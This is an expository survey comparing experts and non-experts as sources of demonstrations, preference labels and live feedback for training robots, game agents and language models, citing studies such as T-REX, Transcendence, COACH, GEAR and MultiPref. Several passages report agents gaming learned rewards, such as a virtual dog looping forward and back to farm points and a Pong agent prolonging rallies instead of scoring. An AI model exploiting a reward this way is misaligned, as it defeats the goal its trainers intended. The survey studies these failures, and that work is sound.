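Telling the software which attempts succeeded did not solve the problem of bad demonstrations in a test by Mandlekar and colleagues. They used 100 pairs of demonstrations, in which one operator put the can in the bin once and threw it out of the bin once from each starting position. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that could use the success marks, completed the task 44.7% of the time. The cloning agent with memory, which did not use the marks, completed it 70.0% of the time. The same Q-learning method had beaten cloning on machine-generated data, so it seems to struggle with human data in particular.

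### Why several styles are harder to copy than one

Two operators can both perform a task flawlessly but in different ways, like the demonstrators who steered to different sides of the tree. Each operator's choice of side is predictable, but in their combined recordings the choice looks random. Even an agent that represents both options instead of averaging them needs more data to learn them.

Memory probably helps because it lets the agent infer from its last few moves which style it is following. This would explain why memory added about 25 percentage points on the Square task with demonstrations from six operators but only about 5 with demonstrations from one.

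Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that differences in path are worth keeping because they show real alternatives, while differences in speed mostly make learning harder. Their robots predict a chunk of several actions at once. Suppose two operators follow the same path from A to D. In the time that one chunk covers, the slow operator reaches B and the fast one reaches D. The training data then pairs the same image with two different chunks, even though both operators took the same path.

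The team trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the camera images, then stretched or compressed each chunk of a recording towards that speed, within limits, and trained the agent on the result. This made fast and slow operators look alike while preserving the slow approach to the socket when inserting a plug. Setting every recording to one speed would have ruined tasks like this, in which speed matters.

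The team tested the method on pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table, where a score of 1 meant perfect completion. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Without the method, the team reached that average only by using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training. Pouring improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. In a separate test on the sandwich and table tasks, agents trained on 60 corrected demonstrations did better than agents trained on 120 uncorrected ones.

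Shi and colleagues never compared one operator with many, so their results don't show that developers should hire fewer people. Their correction also removes variations in a single person's speed, so some of the gain may not come from differences between operators. The recordings came from skilled operators, so the effect isn't due to using novices. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

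Variety in the situations had the opposite effect. With the same amount of data, a random sample from every task gave an average score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for a sample of the tasks most similar to the tests and 0.33 for a sample from only a tenth of the settings. For a fixed number of recordings, it seems better to record similar operators in many kitchens than different operators in the same one.

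### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Collecting demonstrations indiscriminately can fail even on a large scale. Hejna and colleagues cite DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. The developers of the robot model OpenVLA greatly reduced DROID's share of their training data after finding that it made the model worse.

Hejna and colleagues wanted to find the bad demonstrations in a dataset without asking a person to grade them. They score each one by its contribution to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the situation S reveals about the action A:

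I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. If an object appears on the left or the right equally often, an operator who always reaches for it uses both actions equally, so H(A) is 1. The situation fully determines the action, so H(A | S) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0 for an operator who always reaches left, because the action never varies, and also for one who chooses by tossing a coin, because the action doesn't depend on the situation.

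But the measure detects consistency rather than correctness, so an operator who always reaches for the wrong side also scores 1 bit. The method deals with this by assuming that every demonstration eventually succeeds. If novices all share the same clumsy habit, the method could still rate them highly. It can also favour recordings in which the robot just waits, because pauses are easy to predict.

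The software compresses the images and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates the mutual information from how closely similar recordings cluster, and averages the estimate over each whole demonstration. If it scored single moments instead, it would throw away the grasp and keep the easy approach, because exactly when to close the gripper is hard to predict even for good operators.

Filtering improved the agents by 5–10% on the multi-operator datasets that Mandlekar's team had recorded. Another test used recordings of members of the public operating a two-armed robot to pick sweets out of bins. Agents trained on the better-scoring half of these recordings did better than agents trained on all of them, though there were only ten trials of each.

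For two tasks on another robot, the team recorded expert demonstrations and an equal number with deliberate mistakes. Training on the better-scoring half always worked better than training on a random half. But for the task of putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the better-scoring half. The researchers suspect that the task was hard enough for even poor demonstrations to help the agent interpret what it saw.

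### Surpassing the demonstrator by ranking

After filtering, the agent still imitates the best demonstrations it has. It can do better if it learns what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method for learning this goal that needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

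Suppose three clumsy runs take a simulated robot 1, 2 and 3 metres forward. An agent that clones them might learn to cover 3 metres at best. T-REX instead trains a reward model to score each moment so that higher-ranked runs get higher totals. It uses the choice formula from the first section, with β set to 1 and each run's total score as its utility. If the model learns to reward forward movement, an agent trained to maximise its scores can go further than 3 metres. To get more training examples from a few runs, T-REX compares short random excerpts and assumes that an excerpt from a higher-ranked run is better.

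The agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. But the demonstrations for the simulated robots came from partly trained agents, not people, and were ranked by their true scores. Demonstrations of a surgeon's technique don't come with such a ranking. The reward model may also misidentify what made the better runs better. If those runs also happened to be noisier, for example, the agent might learn to make noise.

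With this method, it still seems sensible to have novices provide demonstrations and someone with good judgment rank them. Brown and colleagues also trained good agents without anyone ranking the demonstrations, by using recordings of a gradually improving learner and treating the order of the attempts as the ranking. *TROFI* (2025) applies the same scoring step to a fixed dataset in which only some runs are ranked.

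### Estimating who is good at what

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that requires even less information, only a record of which person gave which demonstration. It learns the best action and each person's skill at the same time, much as a developer might estimate the reliability of preference labellers.

For a choice among n actions, the model assumes that a person with skill ρ in a given situation picks an action with probability

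ρ × (probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/n

When there are four actions and one is clearly best, a demonstrator with a skill ρ of 0.6 picks it 70% of the time. A demonstrator with a ρ of 0 guesses at random and picks it 25% of the time. Skill can vary with the situation, so the software can learn chess endgames from one player and openings from another. Ordinary cloning is the special case in which every demonstrator has a ρ of 1 in every situation.

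The method did better than its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot tasks, a grid world and chess endgames. The average gain was 7%, which is useful but modest, and it depends on mistakes being random. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, the method will tend to treat it as the best action and give lower skill estimates to the few people who act differently. Skill is also hard to separate from the best policy, just as β cannot be separated from the gap between two options using labels alone. A weak player following one policy can make the same moves as a strong player following another.

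### Averaging out mistakes in chess

An agent can outperform every one of its teachers without rankings or skill estimates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500.

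They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its training data suggests, so it performs like the average of its teachers and cannot beat the best of them. As the temperature falls towards 0, it almost always picks the most common move, in effect taking a majority vote of its teachers.

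A position might have one good move and three bad ones. In the first case, 40% of players find the good move and 20% choose each bad move. In the second case, 40% again find the good move, but 45% choose the same bad move, and the other two get 10% and 5%. A model with temperature τ picks each move with probability proportional to its share raised to the power 1/τ.

| Temperature | Good move, scattered mistakes | Good move, shared trap |
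|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 24% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If players are right 40% of the time and there are only two options, a model that learns their most common choice will usually be wrong. With four options, 40% is enough as long as the mistakes are spread across the three wrong options. If the players choose one wrong option more often than the right one, the model ends up worse than they are.

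Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a small number of positions. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too similar to one another. A player rated 1,000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but the same probably isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The data did contain less variety at higher ratings, at least in positions common enough to measure. So training on many beginners' games may produce a decent club player but nothing stronger. The researchers claim only that the method removes errors, not that it finds ideas no human expert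 would have had.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with written facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A language model trained on the writers' texts got over 80% of the facts right. But the writers' mistakes were independent by design, and the paper acknowledges that people outside a field often share misconceptions.

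A model can learn the right answer from a minority of experts if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 5 lawyers in a group of 100 know the right answer to a legal question and the other 95 people share a misconception. If everyone writes about it once, the right answer appears in 5% of the texts. If each lawyer writes about it 30 times, it appears in 150 texts out of 245, and a model trained on them gives the right answer at low temperature. In further simulations, Abreu and colleagues found that this can work even when each writer knows just a small fraction of the facts, if there are enough writers and they rarely stray from their subjects. People writing on the internet probably favor subjects they know to some extent, but a developer who assigns writing tasks at random loses this benefit.

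### The demonstrations an agent needs

Even people who do a task well may choose poor examples of it. Hou and Eiben asked 18 people to steer a simulated agent to a fixed goal with a joystick. Each gave 60 demonstrations and chose the starting positions they thought would help the agent most. Hou and Eiben call them experts, but they were recruited from a university campus and had at most five minutes' practice, which was enough for such a simple task.

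The 18 teachers differed in how they chose starting positions. Nine spread them evenly, two chose them at random, and three began evenly and then switched to random. The other four looked for critical positions with several equally good routes to the goal.

In another round, the agent chose the starting positions for demonstrations. After each attempt, the software calculated how far the agent's predictions of its future reward had been from what followed. If the error was among the largest of the recent attempts, the software requested a demonstration from the starting position that had produced the largest error. These positions differed greatly from those that people had picked. The agent needed about 42% fewer practice steps to learn the task, and people spent less than half as much time.

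The two agents also used different learning algorithms, which could account for some of the faster learning. The reduction in human time is more convincing, since people no longer had to decide where to start.

A third method requested a demonstration whenever the agent seemed stuck. This agent learned faster than the one whose teachers chose the examples, but more slowly than the one that asked for whole demonstrations. Examples of getting out of trouble are valuable, but according to Hou and Eiben, this method used most of its demonstrations on them and had few left to show how to avoid trouble.

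### Written demonstrations for language models

Language models copy written demonstrations in much the same way. Each word a model writes affects the words that follow, so a wrong line early in a proof can spoil the rest. A collection of perfect proofs doesn't show how to notice the wrong line. The mathematician R, who wrote problems for Outlier, showed this by correcting the model's first mistake and letting it continue. The model's mistakes determined where help was needed, much as in the navigation experiment, but only someone who knew mathematics could give it.

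Whether a few expert-written answers beat many ordinary ones probably depends on the question. Ordinary answers are most likely to work for short factual questions, because the correct answer can outnumber scattered mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested existing language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that a lower temperature also improved their answers. Two writers hardly ever produce the same essay or treatment plan, so there is no majority among whole answers. A model might still average out individual quirks, since the chess models coped with positions that occurred only once in their data. But neither the chess experiments nor those with simulated writers compared a small set of expert-written answers with a large set of ordinary ones.

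The robot results suggest that a small set of demonstrations should at least be consistent. A hundred experts who each format and organise their answers differently may be harder to copy than three who have agreed on a style, unless style is the goal, as it is for models fine-tuned on literary writing. Language models have also already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, so more ordinary answers may add little. Experts' time is therefore likely to matter most, as it does for labels, on questions that ordinary writers get wrong in the same way.

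## Can people without expertise teach an agent by judging what it does?

Someone who has never controlled a robot can see whether it is walking or lying on its back. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested whether judgements like this are enough to train an agent without demonstrations or access to the task's score. The researchers judged the paper's backflip task themselves, so the better evidence about non-experts comes from its standard robot tasks and Atari games. Contractors provided the judgements for most of these.

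### Contractors against a perfect judge

The contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell". A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5 hours would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

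To measure how much human error mattered, the team also trained agents on labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as effective as the program's to equally effective. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as 5,500 from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the program's results are averages of three or five, and because one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks.

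Even so, the ratios limit how much an expert could help, because nobody can recognise the higher score more reliably than a program that reads it. If a perfect judge would at best halve the number of labels needed, an expert who takes as long per comparison as the contractors and charges more than twice their wage is not worth hiring for these tasks.

People can beat the program only by rewarding something more useful than the score, as the contractors did in Enduro when they rewarded progress towards overtaking. Human labels also did better than the program's on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers attribute this to having told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. That idea came from the instructions, so the contractors were applying the researchers' expertise.

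The instructions for a two-legged walker also explained which joint to watch, made movement to the right the first priority and used height to break ties. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why agents trained on human labels sometimes did worse on Atari: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and they worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of training. Better scheduling would fix the uneven pace without changing who does the work. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. An expert player might have coped better with them, but using longer clips would probably cost less than hiring an expert.

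The timing of the labels mattered even when a program supplied them without error. When the team collected all the labels at the start of training, the agents sometimes learned strange behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The labels covered only the agent's early behaviour, so the reward model had to extrapolate to everything that came later. Somebody therefore has to keep judging while the agent trains, which is easier to arrange with contractors working in shifts than with a busy specialist.

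Judging can also improve an agent that learns from expert demonstrations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two on nine games. In seven of them, the resulting agent beat one trained by imitation.

### Rewarding an agent while it acts

People have time to look when they compare recorded clips. With live feedback, they reward or punish the agent as they watch it, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action they are judging.

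Most studies of live feedback have involved fewer than ten people, often including the system's designers, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE*. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid them $20 a session. Participants hovered the mouse over a window to rate how well agents were doing at bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze and hide-and-seek. A neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings and took over the rating after ten minutes. The agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same kind of learning and no human feedback.

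The software added people's ratings to the game's own rewards, such as 10 points for finding the treasure, so poor ratings could distort the agent's goal but not replace it. All the participants were novices, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have done better.

The simplest way to use live feedback is to treat it as a score and have the agent maximize it, but this can go wrong even when each reward is sensible. Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog 10 points for each step towards a goal and takes away 5 for each step back. The dog gains 5 points every time it steps forward and back, so it earns more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Earlier researchers had found such loops in agents trained by real people.

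### Praise depends on what the agent did before

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that the reward people give for the same action varies. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50, labelled as praise and treats.

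The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In its first two attempts, it walked through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them or followed the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. The first step of that attempt was identical in all three groups, and the researchers compared the feedback workers gave on it.

| Dog's first two attempts | What the detour meant | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
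|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | Improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | Deterioration | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the agent do worse praised a step that the other people punished. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but those trainers might have been tired. Tiredness can't explain the difference here, because all the groups had already given feedback on two attempts.

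MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this habit. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action, which reinforcement learning defines as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual. V(s) is the total to expect from behaving as usual from s onward. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, 0 once the dog has adopted the detour, and −4 for a dog that already takes the best route.

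COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and changes nothing without feedback. A trainer can therefore praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, stop praising it once the agent has learned it, and punish it later to push the agent towards a better one.

The dog experiment supports only part of this. The formula predicts neutral feedback for a dog that repeats its usual detour, but that dog got the harshest feedback on average, perhaps because people were punishing its lack of progress. However, its group didn't differ significantly from the group that had seen the best route. People's feedback clearly depends on the agent's current behaviour, but the advantage only approximates this relationship.

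An older method, TAMER, predicts how much feedback each action will get and picks the action with the highest prediction. This causes trouble when trainers start giving less praise. Suppose a robot has learned from ten quick clicks that stopping at a ball is worth 10, and that driving forward is worth 5. If the satisfied trainer clicks only once the next time it stops, TAMER lowers its estimate for stopping towards 1, and when the estimate drops below 5 the robot drives forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, which moved forward after getting a single reward for stopping correctly. With COACH, any reward for stopping makes stopping more likely.

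They also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that most people wouldn't think of. To teach the robot to approach a cylinder, for instance, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a large reward, much as animal trainers use a lure. The robot experiment therefore shows what a skilled teacher can do with an algorithm designed for the kind of feedback that ordinary people gave in the dog experiment. The paper doesn't test whether the Mechanical Turk workers could have trained the robot.

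### Using people's judgement only to guide exploration

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong label. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) observe in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward both defines success and guides the agent's exploration. In their method, HuGE, the developer specifies the goal, and people only help with exploration.

People see two situations the agent has already reached and say which is closer to the goal. The software uses these labels to estimate how far situations are from the goal, picks a promising one, sends the agent back to it and lets it explore at random from there. The agent then learns from every trip, without using the labels, by treating wherever it ended up as the place it was meant to reach. If a wrong label sends a robot to the kitchen when the goal is in the living room, the trip is still a valid example of how to get to the kitchen.

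*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to robots that nobody returns to a starting position between attempts. Its system, GEAR, also estimates which situations the robot can reach from where it is, because the most promising situation is useless if the robot can't get back to it.

Suppose 60% of people think a dead end is closer to the goal than a doorway that leads to the goal. A reward model fitted to their labels gives the dead end a higher score, and an agent that maximises the score goes there and stays. GEAR picks places at random, with probabilities based on the estimated distances. With only these two places, it picks each about as often as people voted for it, so the agent still explores from the doorway 40% of the time. It needs 2.5 tries on average to pick the doorway, compared with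 1.7 if 60% had voted for the doorway.

The time needed grows quickly as more people make the same error. When 95% of them favour the dead end, the agent needs 20 tries, and when they are unanimous it may hardly ever try the doorway. Torne and colleagues argue that the agent eventually learns the right behaviour even in the worst case, but this could take a very long time on a real robot.

### Sixty-six crowdworkers and a mailing list

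Balsells and colleagues compared different kinds of judges on a simulated task in which an agent had to find its way between the two farthest of four rooms. They trained it separately on labels from four sources:

| Judges | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk | 66 | 445 |
| People from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computing or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
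| An expert who knew the algorithm well | 1 | 341 |

The researchers saw no loss of performance with non-expert labels. Each crowdworker earned 50 cents for answering 12 questions, which took about two minutes. That comes to $33 for the 66 people, or about 7 cents per label, not counting the platform's fee.

The team screened the crowdworkers, who were not a random sample of the public. They had to hold Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification for reliable workers, and four of the 12 questions had known answers to test them. The team discarded the work of 12 of the original 78 people who failed its requirements. This screening is cheap and easy for a developer to copy, but it removes many of the careless answers that would otherwise set crowdworkers apart from experts.

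The finding also rests on one set of learning curves for one simulated task. The experts' knowledge was of little use because people only had to judge which of two points on a floor plan was closer to a third, and training in robotics doesn't make that much easier.

GEAR also worked on real robots when all the labels came from crowdworkers. One robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 labels from 22 people in an hour. Both started with about ten demonstrations that someone had recorded by remote control. The non-experts' labels were good enough for these tasks, but no experts labeled for comparison, so these runs don't show whether experts would have done better.

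### When a more accurate expert made a worse learner

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) reports simulations in which more expertise sometimes did harm. A contextual bandit is a simple learning problem in which the agent sees a situation, chooses one action and immediately learns whether it was right. Here the agent had to choose a correct label for each item in a dataset. When it was unsure, it consulted a simulated expert, who either recommended an action or penalized the agent for choosing one the expert didn't recommend.

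The researchers varied the expert's accuracy from 20% to 80%. The table shows one learning algorithm's regret on two datasets. Regret is the reward the agent missed by not making the best possible choices, so lower is better.

| Dataset and type of feedback | 20% accurate | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious, recommendation | 111 | 134 | 175 | 137 |
| Delicious, penalty | 101 | 119 | 127 | 140 |
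| Bibtex, recommendation | 123 | 121 | 121 | 122 |
| Bibtex, penalty | 121 | 116 | 121 | 121 |

On Delicious, the least accurate expert produced the best learner with both types of feedback. The expert's accuracy made no clear difference on Bibtex or in the four other combinations of algorithm, dataset and feedback that the researchers list.

Seraj and colleagues attribute the Delicious result to exploration. The agent always followed the expert's recommendations, so an accurate expert kept it on actions already known to work. A less accurate expert often suggested random actions, and the agent discovered more by trying them. The mistakes helped here only because the agent didn't explore enough by itself, whereas in the restaurant simulation described earlier, a teacher's mistakes helped by revealing how close two options were.

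The variety that wrong advice adds is a weak reason to hire less accurate experts. A developer could get the same variety by making the agent occasionally ignore an accurate expert. Real novices might not provide it anyway, because their mistakes aren't spread evenly over all the possible actions, and someone who keeps recommending the same wrong action doesn't widen the search. The simulations do show that a learner can fail to benefit from good advice, so a test that finds no benefit from expertise may reflect a poor learning algorithm.

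### Skilled and unskilled people on the same task

Direct comparisons between real people are more useful, but the ones since GEAR are small. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) studied 16 people and found no significant difference between teachers from computer science and other teachers on two control tasks. Even if the 16 split evenly, a standard test would detect a difference four times out of five only if the two groups' averages differed by about 1.5 times the typical spread between individuals. The study makes a very large advantage for computer scientists unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

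Their method reduces the need for human judgement differently, by training the reward model before anyone gives feedback. The software records an agent moving at random and trains the reward model to give all of that behaviour the lowest possible reward, so people don't have to spend their first few hundred answers confirming that random movement is bad. In tests with a simulated teacher, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly harmed it.

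*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares human ratings with ratings computed from the true score, as Christiano and colleagues did with preference labels. Agents trained on ratings from eight people performed slightly worse than agents trained on the computed ratings. The participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores, but this did little harm to training. If ordinary raters come this close to a perfect rater, an expert could improve on them only a little.

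### Success that anyone can see

In all the human studies above, an untrained person can see whether the agent is succeeding, because the robot moves to the right, the dog avoids the green squares or the arm gets closer to its target. This is partly because of how researchers set up the tasks. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints) from their robot tasks, because people can't see torque in a video. The contractors' results then came close to the perfect judge's on a score that included only what the contractors could see.

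A developer who wants a robot to put less strain on its motors would have to measure torque with a sensor. An expert watching the same clips would hardly judge the strain better than a contractor. For other tasks, such as checking a proof or a drug dose, the evidence is visible but a layperson cannot interpret it, so we can infer little from these results about how well non-experts would do.

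## Do experts and non-experts prefer the same answers?

Judging the quality of a page of fiction or advice about diabetes is harder than judging whether a robot is moving to the right. To find out whether expertise changes people's preferences in the harder cases, researchers need experts and non-experts to judge the same answers.

### The MultiPref comparisons

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Six language models wrote the answers, and two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale that included ties. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the data to train reward models. MultiPref's creators used it to study which comparisons to give to people and which to an AI model.

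In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the same data to compare the two groups. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher who has not yet released the code, but anyone can check the analysis against the public data.

Two people often give different labels, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons, and in the remaining disagreements one group chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Even so, both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models.

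### Why the ranking didn't change

Suppose crowdworkers compare two models' answers 1,000 times and prefer the first model's answer in 550. Experts judge the same pairs and pick the opposite winner in 92. If 46 of those reversals favour each model, the first model still wins 550 comparisons. It stays ahead as long as no more than 70 of the 92 go against it. A ranking depends only on the net effect of the reversals, but all 92 affect anyone who uses the individual labels.

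In MultiPref, switching from the experts' labels to the crowdworkers' changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Two neighbours swap places when the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the relative shift between two neighbours has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives the pair separated by 0.8 points a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

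A longer ranking would be less stable, because more models in the same range leave smaller gaps. If K models are evenly spaced and each pair of neighbours has a probability p of swapping, then approximately

P(order changes) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

This formula closely reproduces Jha's estimates:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
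| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 99.97% |

The changes behind the 86% would be small. With nine pairs and a 20% chance that each swaps, about two pairs of neighbours would trade places, and the best model would rarely end up near the bottom. The estimate also assumes that models Jha didn't test would shift as much as these six did. Still, it means that an unchanged ranking of six models is poor evidence that a ranking of twenty would survive a change of annotators.

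### How much of the disagreement comes from expertise?

The two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of the comparisons, leaving no expert majority. Using the whole dataset therefore requires a rule for split votes, and the result depends heavily on that rule. Suppose one expert prefers answer A, while the other expert and both crowdworkers prefer B. The two groups have picked opposite winners if the rule counts the experts' split as a vote for A, but not if it counts the split as a tie.

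| How the rule treats a split vote | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|
| A if either person chose A, otherwise B | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either person chose A, otherwise a tie | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| B if either person chose B, otherwise a tie | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the comparison out | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Jha attributes the one changed ranking to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

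The last two rows describe the same cases. Both 2.5% of 10,461 and 9.2% of 2,885 are about 265 comparisons. This means both experts opposed both crowdworkers about once in 40 comparisons. Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because people tend to agree on easier items. But when the experts disagree with each other, the crowdworkers have no shared expert answer to contradict.

Even those 265 cases don't show that expertise matters. If experts and crowdworkers were equally skilled, and each person independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time through random error, ignoring ties. To test whether expertise matters, one could regroup the four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and count how often those pairs oppose each other, but Jha doesn't report such a test.

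Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, gives another reason for doubt. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged the same answers, and they picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. That is almost the same share as in MultiPref, even though neither MT-Bench group consisted of crowdworkers.

Experts and crowdworkers probably have somewhat different preferences on general prompts, but most of their disagreement could be noise. The win-rate shifts that Jha measured had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the six models appear equally often in MultiPref, each has about 3,500 comparisons, and random disagreement between equally skilled groups would typically shift a win rate by about 1 point.

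### Crowdworkers and professional translators

The two groups' rankings can differ greatly if non-experts favour something that one kind of system does more often. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found this in news translation. Crowdworkers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 to 6, to rate ten translations of each text taken from a 2020 competition. Some translations were by humans and the rest by machines. The average scores for some of the English-to-German translations were as follows.

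| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals saw a large gap in quality between human and machine translations, while the crowdworkers saw hardly any. One of the human translations was a paraphrase, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked two machine translations higher. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

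The rankings differed even more for translations from Chinese into English. The crowdworkers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The professionals put the two human translations first and second, but the crowdworkers put one of them seventh.

Each segment received one rating from crowdworkers and three from professionals, so the crowd's scores contain more random error. But averaging over 1,418 segments for German or 2,000 for English removes most of that error. Additional crowd ratings would mainly measure the crowd's preference for literal translation more precisely.

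Freitag and colleagues asked another group of translators to mark every error and say how serious it was, to find out what the professionals had objected to. Most of the serious errors were mistranslated words or phrases. This group ranked the systems in largely the same order as the professionals who had only given scores.

Translation researchers had already seen crowdworkers overlook such errors. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an evaluation covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. Today's systems translate far better than those of 2020, so the scores are out of date. But crowdworkers probably still miss errors that professionals catch, since the errors in better translations are subtler. Professionals marked errors in much the same way for *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026),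 a study of literary translation.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and non-experts can have opposite preferences in fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models each produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

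In the first round, the AI models worked only from a prompt containing 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the second, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| AI and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
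| Prompted AI: better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI: better written? | 58% | 70% |

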